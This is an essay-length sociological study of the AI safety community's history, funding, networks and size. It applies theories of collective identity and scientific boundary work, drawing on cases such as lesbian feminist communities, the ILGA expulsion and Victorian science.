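# Collective identity and boundary work in the AI safety community

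## The AI safety community and the groups around it

The AI safety community is a loose network of people and organisations who call their work AI safety or AI alignment (making AI systems act in accordance with human values). Many of them care most about catastrophes, particularly existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The network formed after 2000, first around a small institute and some blogs, then with the help of a philanthropic movement, and only later inside university departments and AI companies. It has no formal membership or licensing, so two people who work on the same problem can disagree about whether they belong to the same community.

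The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the field's boundaries influence which research gets priority and whose concerns institutions hear. They define an AI safety project as one that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Many AI safety researchers would probably agree with this definition, they write, but often speak and act as though the field were narrower. Taken literally, the definition covers a study of racial bias in hiring software, which many people in AI safety and AI ethics alike would call AI ethics.

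Two sociological concepts are relevant to who counts as a member of the AI safety community, who gets to decide, and what follows from the decision. Collective identity is roughly a person's felt connection with a wider community. Boundary work is the drawing of lines that put some activities outside a field. Using either concept requires knowing which groups are involved.

### Rationalists and effective altruists

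The rationalist community formed around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its name has little to do with the rationalism of Descartes or Leibniz. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, based in Berkeley, California, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its original purpose was nearly the opposite of its present one. By MIRI's own account, the founders wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, but changed course within about three years, once Yudkowsky realised that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem in itself.

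In 2006, Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and others began writing a group blog, Overcoming Bias, about how to form accurate beliefs despite habits such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, in 2009. *A Brief History of LessWrong* describes how a long run of daily posts, the Sequences, drew a large community of readers and writers there. The posts covered decision theory, morality and AI as well as reasoning, so readers who came for advice on thinking clearly also encountered the argument about AI risk. Activity fell so far in 2015 and 2016 that some declared the site dead, and a team under Oliver Habryka rebuilt it in 2017.

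Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of helping others, has its roots in Oxford. At first its adherents had only a joking name for themselves, "super-hardcore do-gooder". William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the movement, records in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that seventeen people involved in the new Centre for Effective Altruism chose the current name on 3 December 2011. Early on, the movement focused largely on causes such as malaria nets and deworming. Some members then took up longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because most of the people who will ever live may live then. Longtermists place great value on even a small reduction in the chance of extinction, and AI came to look like one of the most likely causes of extinction.

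Oxford also housed the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. The institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) became a New York Times best-seller and brought the worry about AI to readers beyond rationalist blogs. The book also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in Transformer, an online publication about AI.

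### Machine-learning researchers and AI ethicists

Few academics took part in the AI safety community at first. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that most of them dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion.

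*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two American universities, gave engineers something to work on. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), treat it as the point where philosophical concerns became a technical agenda, and list its five problems:

- negative side effects, the damage a system does on the way to its goal;
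- reward hacking, where a system scores well by a route that defeats the purpose;
- scalable oversight, or supervising work that people cannot check in full;
- safe exploration, or trying new actions without disaster;
- robustness to distributional shift, or behaving well in conditions unlike the training data.

A researcher can work on any of these without holding a view about human extinction. This allowed people to do AI safety research without being rationalists or effective altruists, and the leading AI companies and several universities and nonprofits now employ people to do it.

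The AI ethics community consists of researchers and advocates who study bias, injustice and other harms of AI in use, such as facial-analysis software that makes more mistakes on darker-skinned women. Its institutions include the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York that *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) dates to November 2017, and two conferences, FAccT and AIES, which followed within months. Commentators often set the AI ethics and AI safety communities against each other, and some members do too. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and one of the best-known figures in AI ethics, objected that EA was driving the research agenda of AI as a whole.

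### Shared people, money and places

For years, the most important donor was Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which has close ties to effective altruism. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a compilation of 323 dated events, puts the foundation's yearly spending on technical safety research at $1.19 million in 2015 and $81.7 million at the 2021 peak. Now called Coefficient Giving, it has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, according to Transformer. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the outlet's criticism of the field's closeness a little more credible.

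The same article traces the connections of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. METR's founder and several researchers came from leading AI companies. It has also hired people from the EA-linked organisations Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy (which advises donors) and 80,000 Hours (which gives career advice). METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano. Christiano had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at a US government AI centre. He is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving.

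Much of the field is also concentrated around San Francisco Bay and in London, and in rationalist and EA circles researchers sometimes live with, date and talk online only to each other. These ties affect hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that hiring someone you already know is "just so much easier", because checking a stranger takes time.

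The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, does have a formal entry rule. It admits authors who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting good alignment work to LessWrong. Its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough.

### FTX and the Future Fund

A second very large donor, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, appeared in 2022 and was gone by the end of the year. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, promised to give away his entire fortune, which at one point exceeded $22 billion. He told journalists that he had gone into finance only because of "earning to give", the EA idea of taking a well-paid job to donate more. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) describes the charitable side of the business, including the FTX Future Fund, the part that mattered most to AI safety. The fund launched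 in February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million, and perhaps $1 billion, in its first year.

The FTX Future Fund (2022) announced in its first public update that by June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Effective altruism received $34 million of this and artificial intelligence $20 million, though AI had the most individual grants, 76. The fund gave more than a hundred "regrantors" their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. It hoped that their personal networks would turn up projects its staff had never heard of. Its open call for applications was partly an attempt to reach people outside those networks. The call drew over 1,700 applications, but most of those that interested the staff came from people already working in the fund's areas or from the EA community.

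Some of the money went to people outside the fund's circle, such as Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, who got $1.5 million for alignment theory. But the largest sums went to organizations close to the fund. Kahn lists $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million for Longview. Longview's advisers included MacAskill, who also advised the fund, and Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund.

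FTX failed in November 2022 when it could not repay its customers, whose deposits had gone to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. A jury later convicted him of fraud. Reynolds (2022) reports in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the fund's staff resigned on 10 November, citing possible "deception or dishonesty". *A Genealogy of AI Safety* estimates that about $32 million had reached AI safety by then, some of which recipients had to return. The community lost money and also became publicly associated with the fraud, and many people responded by distancing themselves from effective altruism.

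### Dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and two others found the institute that becomes MIRI |
| 2005 | The Future of Humanity Institute opens |
| 2009 | LessWrong opens |
| December 2011 | Effective altruism gets its name |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| January 2015 | A conference in Puerto Rico brings mainstream AI researchers into the discussion of safety |
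| 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appears; the Center for Human-Compatible AI opens at Berkeley |
| February 2018 | FAccT (at first under the name FAT*) and AIES hold their first meetings |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
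| 17 November 2023 | OpenAI's board, two of whose members have ties to EA, dismisses the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days |
| April 2024 | The Future of Humanity Institute closes |
| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving |

By late 2026, several familiar features of the AI safety community have changed. MIRI, which once considered public persuasion a distraction, now campaigns for a halt to AI development until someone solves alignment, and its president, Nate Soares, spoke at a street protest in San Francisco in March 2026. Governments have become large funders, overtaking philanthropy around 2023 according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. In 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The community has kept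 its reputation for closeness, and *Whose Safety?*, a critique from November 2026, still describes a "dynamic, yet insular" community that grew up mainly outside universities.

### How many people

About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of them did technical research and 500 worked in policy, governance and advocacy. These are rough estimates from a list of organisations, with staff numbers taken largely from the organisations' websites. The list gave Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 technical staff, for example, but a member of the center thought the true number was about 18. The total is probably much higher by now, since training fellowships alone expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, although not all of them will find jobs in the field. The AI companies' own safety teams remain small, and Olson (2026), in *Anthropic,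 OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that their staff might fit on one transatlantic flight.

Counting the people in the field requires first deciding who belongs to it. The 2025 list leaves out researchers who study the same problems at organisations without a safety label, but it includes 15 people at the AI Now Institute, which is as much a part of the AI ethics community as any organisation.

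Most people who now publish on AI safety seem to have no institutional tie to the community. At the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), safety papers rose from 9 in 2019, or 0.3% of those accepted, to 999 in 2026, or 8.3%, before that year's NeurIPS. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 with retrievable text. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, and the search for links will have missed some, but the gap is too wide for such errors to explain. Whether these people count as members of the community depends on whether membership is defined by research topic or by connections.

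### Kinds of evidence

Researchers who have studied the community directly disagree about what it is. In a project at Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, instead finds a "space between fields", where universities, companies, nonprofits and governments trade with one another. I suspect the two teams differ partly because they looked in different places.

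Ahmed's group studied web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions, where community-builders are most active. The sociologists studied experiments, co-authorship and job advertisements, which involve people who also have ties to other institutions.

Other evidence comes from interviews, surveys, public statements and publication records. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), 17 experts answered a standard list of interview questions, and Transformer notes that "being too insular" was among their chief complaints about their field. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, by Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, examines how effective altruists use claims to technical expertise to justify their giving, which is more relevant to authority than to belonging. Few studies apply theories of both collective identity and boundary work to the AI safety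 community, so most of the case for either theory has to rely on material gathered for other purposes.

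## Theory: how movements form a collective identity

Sociologists developed the theory of collective identity by studying protest movements, and most of the evidence below comes from feminist and gay rights groups. Many AI safety researchers have well-paid jobs and have never been on a march, so it is unclear how much of the theory applies to them.

### Why class and incentives were not enough

Peace, anti-nuclear, feminist and gay rights groups grew quickly in Western countries from the 1960s. European scholars called them the "new social movements" to distinguish them from the labour movement. Marxists explained a movement by its members' shared economic position. This explanation fit trade unions reasonably well, but opponents of nuclear power came from different classes and were not asking for higher wages.

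American sociologists of the 1970s took a different approach, known as resource mobilisation, which assumed that there are always plenty of discontented people and that a movement appears when organisers find the money, staff and political openings to mobilise them. This left unclear why any particular person would take part. A disarmament treaty protects people who stayed at home as much as those who marched, and one more marcher makes hardly any difference, so a self-interested person should leave the marching to others. Economists call this the free-rider problem. The usual answer was that organisations give participants benefits that nobody else can get, such as legal help from a union. That answer worked less well for the feminist groups of the late 1960s, many of which were small circles of women who met to compare their experiences of work, sex and childbirth.

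Many scholars concluded that people took part in movements because they had come to see themselves as members of a group, and that belonging was itself a reason to act. The encyclopedia entry *Collective Identity* (2022) dates this change of emphasis to the 1980s. The movements may not have been new in this respect. Verta Taylor and Nancy Whittier, in a chapter of Johnston and Klandermans's *Social Movements and Culture* (1995), point to research suggesting that people in every kind of movement, old or new, have to build an identity before they can make sense of their grievances. If so, the theory isn't limited to protest of a particular period or type.

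### Melucci: identity as a process

The Italian sociologist Alberto Melucci, who also has a chapter in the 1995 volume, developed the most ambitious version of the theory. Journalists, opponents and a movement's own leaders all speak of "the movement" as though it were a single actor with a single purpose. Melucci thought this unity was a result, often fragile, that researchers had been taking for granted when they needed to explain it.

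Alberto Melucci uses "collective identity" to mean the process by which people negotiate a shared definition of the ends of their action, the means they have, and the field in which they act, including its allies, opponents and limits. They never settle the definition for good, and parts of it may contradict one another. The process also requires regular contact between members and some emotional investment, so bargaining alone cannot produce an identity.

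Some people in AI safety want above all to prevent extinction, while others want to reduce harms of every kind. Some do research inside AI companies, while others campaign to stop those companies. They also disagree about their field of action, where an AI company can look like an employer, an ally or the main opponent. Melucci treats such arguments as part of how a group forms a collective identity, so they do not show that the community lacks one. On his account, a collective identity begins to fail when people stop negotiating and can no longer act together.

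Melucci's own example is the Italian women's movement of the 1970s. Melucci recorded group sessions with activists on video and watched how they built a common position out of their differences. Consciousness-raising groups (small circles whose members compared experiences) wanted to work on members' emotional lives, while professional women wanted a place in public life. Some groups wrote and made art for other women, and others ran housing and health services. The same tensions often existed within a single group. A very loose form of organisation held the movement together, in which long quiet periods of meeting and talking supported short, intense public campaigns. The sessions were artificial, as Melucci says any such intervention must be, but they revealed disagreements that a manifesto would have hidden.

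A group's identity also depends on other people recognising it as distinct, and Melucci counts even hostile recognition. Members and outsiders always define the group somewhat differently, and a crisis can widen that gap. The group may then rethink its aims, or keep its activities separate so that each still makes sense. If neither works, it may break up or develop the kind of rigid identity found in sects.

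### Taylor and Whittier: lesbian feminist communities

The process Melucci describes is hard to observe without filming activists who agree to take part. Taylor and Whittier made the concept of collective identity easier to use by dividing it into boundaries, consciousness and negotiation. Their paper, *Collective Identity in Social Movement Communities* (1992), studies American lesbian feminism from the early 1970s.

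Boundaries mark the group off from those who dominate it. The Women's Action Collective in Columbus, Ohio, owned a house in the 1970s and barred men from every room except the bookshop. Consciousness is the group's shared understanding of its position and interests. In these communities it included the view that being a lesbian was a political strategy as well as, or instead of, a sexual preference. Negotiation covers the symbols and everyday acts by which members resist the existing order. Taylor and Whittier's 1995 chapter calls this the politicisation of everyday life, and one member of the Columbus collective said that they learned to "examine everything you do for political consistency". Women wore comfortable, unfeminine clothes, spelled "women" as "womyn" to remove the word "men", and tried to keep their relationships strictly equal.

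The language and dress that marked someone as a feminist changed over time. Radical feminists of the late 1960s borrowed their vocabulary from the male-dominated left, whereas those who joined in the mid-1970s spoke of being "woman-identified". In the 1990s, some veterans were appalled when young lesbian feminists wore miniskirts. Taylor and Whittier interpret the intensity of such disputes as a sign that clothes helped determine who counted as a feminist.

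They also argue that politics spreads into more of members' daily lives when members see themselves as a certain kind of person than when they merely share an activity or a limited aim. Many of the radical feminists of the 1970s still organised their lives around feminism twenty years later, in jobs such as helping rape survivors or teaching women's studies. In AI safety, people who say "I am a rationalist" are claiming this kind of identity, unlike people who say "I work on robustness".

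People can share a social position without sharing an identity. In *Identity Politics, Consciousness Raising, and Visibility Politics*, Whittier describes how Black, Latina and white feminists formed separate but related feminist identities in the 1970s. Many Black feminists thought that someone with no commitment to anti-racism was not fully a feminist. Whittier concludes that a collective identity is an interpretation of a group's position, which members arrive at by talking and acting together. Two people with the same job at the same AI company could therefore have quite different collective identities.

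The three parts carry over to other cases, at least as labels. A 1998 study of dreadlocks by Kuumba and Ajanaku, listed in the University of Wisconsin's reading list *Identity, Consciousness, Emotions*, uses almost the same terms. But Taylor and Whittier designed their scheme for groups that resist domination. In a chapter on the same list, Morris and Braine argue that liberation movements differ in key ways from movements about a social problem. AI safety looks more like a social-problem movement, and it has billionaire donors. Its members may draw boundaries and share a way of thinking, but it is harder to say what oppression their everyday habits would resist.

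The scheme also assumes that a group becomes cohesive by opposing another. Ghaziani (2011) describes this "us versus them" model as taken for granted and argues that gay identity has partly moved beyond it, because assimilation can mute a group's sense of difference. Levitsky (2007), in *Niche Activism*, found that activists in specialised organisations still developed a unified movement identity, so a division of labour need not split a movement.

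### Identity, interest and ideology

Francesca Polletta and James Jasper reviewed this literature in *Collective Identity and Social Movements* (2001) and offered a narrower definition. Collective identity, in their account, is a person's cognitive, moral and emotional connection with a wider community, category, practice or institution. The connection may be with people one has never met. Polletta and Jasper describe four questions that scholars had used identity to answer:

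- Why does a group emerge when it does, and around these particular claims? Interests do not come ready-made, and people have to decide that they are "workers" or "women" before they can have interests as such.
- Why do people join? Some feel an obligation to the group, or enjoy belonging to it, even when it offers them no material reward.
- Why do activists choose certain tactics? They may prefer those that suit their idea of who they are. A group that believes in equality may refuse to elect a leader, even if a leader would get more done.
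- What cultural effects follow? A movement that wins no new law may still change what it means to be gay or to be a woman.

In explanations based on interest, people act because they expect to gain. Identity involves no such calculation, though a person can have both motives. Identity is less clearly distinct from ideology. Taylor and Whittier treat the two as analogous and prefer the term "collective identity" partly because they associate "ideology" with nineteenth-century class struggle. Polletta and Jasper distinguish them by feeling, since identity includes warmth towards fellow members and an ideology need not.

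Their distinction is the more useful one for AI safety. A professor can believe that AI may cause human extinction and still dislike being around rationalists, while someone else may enjoy their company but doubt the argument. Ideology and identity can also conflict, as Brown-Saracino and Ghaziani (2009) found in the Chicago Dyke March, where a contradiction between the organisers' ideology and their identity made it harder to mobilise people.

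### Labels from outside

Outsiders sometimes name a group before its supposed members do. Polletta and Jasper's example is "Hispanic", a category that outsiders in the United States applied to people who might have called themselves Mexican, Cuban or Puerto Rican. They argue that such a label becomes a collective identity only if those people accept it to some extent. An imposed identity is a label that outsiders apply whether or not anyone accepts it. A critic who calls every AI safety researcher an effective altruist is imposing an identity, and a researcher may lose a job or a chance to be heard because of the label, even if it is wrong.

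Outsiders' claims can also change how a movement's members see themselves. In a 2002 study of animal rights activists, Einwohner describes two ways they respond to opponents' claims about them. In "identity disconfirmation", activists reject the claims, and in "identity recasting", they give them a more positive meaning. Either way, they define themselves partly in their opponents' terms.

Taylor and Whittier note that an identity can become detached from the community that created it, so that strangers recognise and adopt it. In this sense, someone can become a rationalist just by reading.

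### Gamson: expulsions as messages

Much of the theory treats boundaries as good for a movement because they build solidarity. Joshua Gamson thought this neglected the fights over where to draw them. His *Messages of Exclusion* (1997) examines two expulsions from 1991–94. The Michigan Womyn's Music Festival, a feminist event for women, expelled transsexual women. The International Lesbian and Gay Association (ILGA) expelled the North American Man/Boy Love Association (NAMBLA), which defended sex between men and boys and wanted to abolish age-of-consent laws.

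ILGA had tolerated NAMBLA's membership for years. According to OutHistory's *NAMBLA and LGBT Politics, 1978-1994*, some gay activists had defended the group's freedom of speech while rejecting its views, and many feminists had opposed it all along. ILGA then gained consultative status at the United Nations, becoming the first organisation to represent gay and lesbian interests there. In 1993, opponents of gay rights seized on NAMBLA's membership, which put that status at risk. Many gay and lesbian leaders said conservatives were using NAMBLA as a prop, but still supported its expulsion.

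Gamson noticed that the boundaries a movement announced were a poor guide to who actually took part, which suggests that expulsions do more than remove people. Gamson therefore reads internal disputes about membership as public communications whose content depends on the audience. ILGA was telling the United Nations and its member governments that gay rights had nothing to do with child abuse. In a passage quoted in *Transgender Inclusion and Feminism* (Stepleton, 2006), Gamson argues that political systems often give rights and resources to groups with clear boundaries, so activists are wise to guard theirs.

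Outsiders may not believe the message that an exclusion is meant to send. The United Nations suspended ILGA in 1994 despite the expulsion, and according to OutHistory, the association regained its status only in June 2011. Press coverage can also focus on the exclusion itself. *Men at the March* (2016), a study of newspaper coverage, found that when organisers of Take Back the Night marches against sexual violence kept men out, reporters often wrote about the controversy over that decision.

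Stepleton applied Gamson's idea to four feminist organisations in New York that were deciding whether to include transgender people. A theatre collective admitted transgender women but not transgender men. A sex shop eventually hired both, with little argument. An anti-violence group had opened its self-defence classes to transgender women in the early 1990s and was still reconsidering its policy. A lesbian television programme asked a volunteer who had transitioned to male to stay on as executive producer. Stepleton attributes the different outcomes to whom each group served. This is plausible, but with only four groups and as few as two interviews in each, other explanations are just as good. For instance, the shop was hierarchical and gave staff little say, and some members of the theatre collective threatened to stop raising money unless they got their way.

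### Can the theory be wrong?

Scholars can use collective identity to explain why people march, what they wear and whom they expel, so the concept risks explaining too much. Polletta and Jasper kept their definition narrow partly for this reason. Melucci had already complained that the term was becoming a passe-partout, or master key, that scholars used in place of the old search for a movement's essence.

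The main theorists locate collective identity in different places. Polletta and Jasper locate it in the individual, Taylor and Whittier in the group's shared definition of itself, and Melucci in the interactions between members. A survey that asks people whether they consider themselves effective altruists measures identity in Polletta and Jasper's sense, but captures little of the interaction that interested Melucci. He warned researchers against treating the sum of members' opinions as a movement, and against assuming that leaders' documents represent everyone's views. Both warnings apply to research on the AI safety community, because much of the evidence comes from surveys and public statements.

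A more serious charge is that the concept is circular. A sociologist who says people marched because they had a collective identity, and then offers the march as proof that they had one, has explained nothing. Melucci admits that a concept and the facts it picks out form a circle, but denies that the circle is vicious so long as the concept helps researchers see more in the facts. I think this is a fair defence of identity as a tool for description. It does not support the claim that identity causes people to act, because testing that claim requires measuring identity separately from the action, and preferably beforehand.

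*Collective Identity* reports that studies in social psychology consistently find that the more people identify with a group, the more inclined they are to protest on its behalf. But people who are inclined to protest may not do so, and activism probably also strengthens identification. The radical feminists who built their whole lives around feminism had been shaped by years of activism, whatever first brought them in. A correlation measured at a single point in time cannot show whether people identified with a movement before or after they joined it.

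Interest is the strongest rival explanation. ILGA had a seat at the United Nations to protect, which could explain why it expelled NAMBLA without any appeal to identity. Identity explains more when people act against their interests, such as by turning down a better-paid job or keeping a label that has become embarrassing. An identity explanation would be weaker if people took up and dropped a label exactly as the rewards for it rose and fell, while their friendships, work and opinions stayed the same. It would also be weaker if strength of identification did not help predict who joined or stayed after accounting for people's pay, beliefs and personal contacts. Personal contacts matter here because someone may follow a friend into a group without feeling any attachment to the group itself.

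For the AI safety community, the theory leads to four expectations that evidence could contradict:

1. People who call themselves rationalists or effective altruists should show it in more of their lives, such as where they live, what they eat and how they talk, than people who simply do AI safety research. If the two groups live much alike, the labels probably describe a job or an opinion.
2. After a scandal, people who identify strongly should be slower to leave than people who hold the same beliefs but feel less attached. If only career prospects predict who leaves, interest is the better explanation.
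3. When a label becomes costly, people should drop it in public sooner than they give up the friendships, habits and commitments that went with it. If all of these go together, the identity itself has weakened. If the label goes and nothing else ever changes, it may have been little more than a convenience.
4. Declarations about who does not belong should become more frequent when journalists, governments or donors are watching, and should have little to do with how large a part the excluded people actually played. If members exclude people just as firmly in private, and only those who had been causing practical problems, Gamson's account does not fit.

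## Theory: how boundary work separates insiders from outsiders

The gay and lesbian activists whom Gamson studied expelled a group to protect their movement's reputation and its seat at the United Nations. Scientists also declare that certain people do not belong, usually to protect their credibility. Sociologists call this boundary work. They developed the theory by studying scientists, so it needs less adapting to fit AI safety researchers than a theory based on protest movements would.

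### The demarcation problem

Philosophers have tried since antiquity to say what distinguishes science from everything else, a question they call the demarcation problem. Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, tells its history as a series of failures. Aristotle thought science required certainty and knowledge of causes. By this standard, medieval astronomers, who predicted the movements of the planets without explaining them, were craftsmen. Galileo and Newton gave up the demand for causes but kept the demand for certainty. By the mid-nineteenth century, most thinkers accepted that any scientific theory might be wrong, so they looked to "the scientific method" instead, but could not agree on what it was.

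Karl Popper later proposed that a theory is scientific if some possible observation would refute it. Laudan objected that this standard would make flat-Earthers scientists, since observations can refute their claims and already have. He concluded that the fields people call sciences vary too much to share any feature that makes their claims more trustworthy, and that philosophers should stop trying to define what separates science from non-science.

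In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn pointed out that people separate science from non-science every day, even though philosophers haven't settled how to define the difference. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and America's National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics. Because careers and a great deal of money depend on such decisions, Gieryn studied how scientists draw the line in practice rather than where it truly lies.

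Thomas Gieryn defined boundary work as attributing selected characteristics to science, such as its methods, values or organisation, to mark some other activity as outside it. He was much more interested in what scientists tell the public and politicians than in what they do in the laboratory.

### Tyndall: one science, two descriptions

The physicist John Tyndall gave popular lectures at the Royal Institution in London. He wanted public money and university places for science, which had little of either in Victorian Britain, and he faced competition from the clergy and engineers.

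The churches had power over education and could keep science out of it. They also offered their own explanations of natural events. The government called for national prayers during a cattle plague in 1865 and a cholera epidemic in 1866. When the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid, clergymen credited the nation's prayers. Tyndall supported a proposal to test the power of prayer by having the whole country pray for the patients of one hospital and comparing death rates before and after. Nobody ran the experiment, but the proposal caused a furious debate.

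Engineers were a problem because they seemed to manage without science. Many Britons believed that self-taught craftsmen had built the steam engine and the telegraph, which made it hard to argue that progress required paying scientists. Tyndall also clashed with engineers while he was a scientific adviser on lighthouses. He wanted more basic research, but they were content with what they already knew. The authorities sided with the engineers, and he resigned in protest in 1882.

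When Tyndall contrasted science with religion, he called it empirical, because scientists check their theories against observed facts, and he stressed its practical uses. When he contrasted it with engineering, he called it theoretical. Brewers, he said, had learned from experience which conditions made good beer but not why, so they could not explain why a batch went sour. In this contrast he played down usefulness, asking what the practical value of Homer's *Iliad* was. This had a political advantage, since Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, often argued that industry could pay for any profitable research.

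Gieryn suggests that the campaign worked. By 1914 the government was spending £2 million a year on civil science, or 3.6% of all civil expenditure. But Tyndall had died in 1893, and spending could have risen for many other reasons. The evidence that he changed his description of science to suit his opponent is much stronger, because it comes from his own lectures and essays.

### The phrenologists of Edinburgh

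Phrenologists, unlike most clergymen and engineers, claimed to be scientists. They believed that the brain consists of separate organs, each responsible for a mental faculty such as benevolence or wit, and that bumps on the skull show each organ's size. George Combe, their leading advocate in Edinburgh, passed for a legitimate scientist until at least 1820. The anatomists at the city's medical school and other members of its intellectual elite then argued that he was not one.

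The quarrel was partly about religion. Combe thought phrenology could settle religious questions, and phrenologists traced piety to the size of an organ of "veneration". His critics replied that a man with a religious mission could not judge evidence fairly. They may also have feared that the Church would blame science as a whole for phrenology.

The two sides also disagreed about evidence. Combe held that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, controls sexual activity and is larger in men than in women. The philosopher William Hamilton took measurements and found the opposite. Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, in which the practitioner judged sizes by feel, so exact measurements were irrelevant. He told his audiences to observe nature and decide for themselves. Hamilton thought the public too ignorant to judge, and challenged Combe to find one practising anatomist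 who would stake his reputation on phrenology.

Combe lost his fight to have phrenology accepted as a science. Edinburgh University refused him its chair of Logic, the Edinburgh School of Arts closed its lecture halls to phrenologists, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Scientists later adopted some phrenological ideas about the brain but still did not accept Combe as a scientist.

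If phrenology had won, the anatomists might have lost standing and students, and experts in general would have lost authority to popular opinion. Combe, on the other side, needed scientific credentials for his political reforms, such as his campaign for prisons to train inmates for jobs that suited their innate abilities, which phrenologists would identify by feeling the inmates' heads.

### The 1982 report on scientific secrecy

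By the 1980s American scientists had the public funding that Tyndall had wanted, and their problem was keeping the government from controlling their work. Reagan administration officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American research to build weapons. In August 1982 the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering conference in San Diego, on the grounds that some of the research, though unclassified, had military uses.

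The National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) came out the following month. Dale Corson chaired its panel, which included scientists and representatives of industry and government. Corson was a nuclear physicist whom the Federation of American Scientists (2012) remembers mainly for leading Cornell University peacefully through the Vietnam era.

The panel argued that universities had contributed very little to the leaks, and blamed equipment sales, spies and companies that broke trade law. It described university research as the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake, which did not produce recipes for weapons. It also argued that secrecy would hold back American science, because researchers need to see one another's results to find the mistakes.

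However, the panel also argued that America's military and civilian technological lead depended on its basic research, and hinted that the government should fund more of it. Gieryn observes that the panel presented basic research as remote from weapons when discussing secrecy, but as close to them when discussing funding. Strictly speaking, the two claims are compatible, since basic knowledge can take years to become hardware. The National Academy of Sciences also recorded an argument against its own boundary, that the gap between scientific research and military operations was narrowing as weapons grew more sophisticated.

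### Why people draw boundaries, and how they choose them

From these cases Gieryn derived three occasions on which boundary work is likely:

- **Expansion.** People claim authority over a domain that a rival holds, as Tyndall did against the clergy and the engineers.
- **Expulsion.** People label rivals within a field as outsiders, with words such as "pseudo" or "amateur", as the anatomists did to Combe. The 1983 paper calls the goal monopolisation. "Expulsion" is the term in Gieryn's later book *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, which also covers disputes over cold fusion and organic farming.
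- **Protection of autonomy.** People place the blame for harmful consequences outside their field, as the Academy's panel did.

All three could occur in AI safety. Researchers might argue that governments should take advice on AI from experts in catastrophic risk rather than experts in older kinds of technology policy (expansion). They might say a critic is not a real safety researcher (expulsion). If an AI company used their published methods to build a more dangerous product, researchers might say the company alone was responsible (protection of autonomy).

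To explain what people say on these occasions, Gieryn combined two older theories of ideology. In one, ideologies help people cope with "strains", or conflicting demands on them. In the other, people use ideologies as weapons to advance their interests. Scientists, for example, should strive to be first with a discovery, yet be too modest to fight over the credit. Their work is also both theoretical and empirical, and both pure and applied. Gieryn argued that strains like these give scientists several ways to describe themselves, and that their interests determine which one they use in public.

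Members of the AI safety community do technical research, but many also see it as a moral cause, and some want to be independent of AI companies even though they rely on them for access to models. The same researcher could accurately describe the field to a computer science department as a way of making software reliable and to a longtermist donor as a way of preventing extinction.

Gieryn denied that boundary work implies bad faith. Science really is both pure and applied, so Tyndall was not lying to either audience. Gieryn also thought that anyone who dismisses such descriptions as illusions must assume that the public is gullible and scientists are thoroughly cynical. This is a good reason not to presume dishonesty, but it does not establish that every speaker was sincere, because a cynic can also choose true statements to suit an audience. Settling that would require private letters or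 conversations, and Gieryn relied mostly on public statements.

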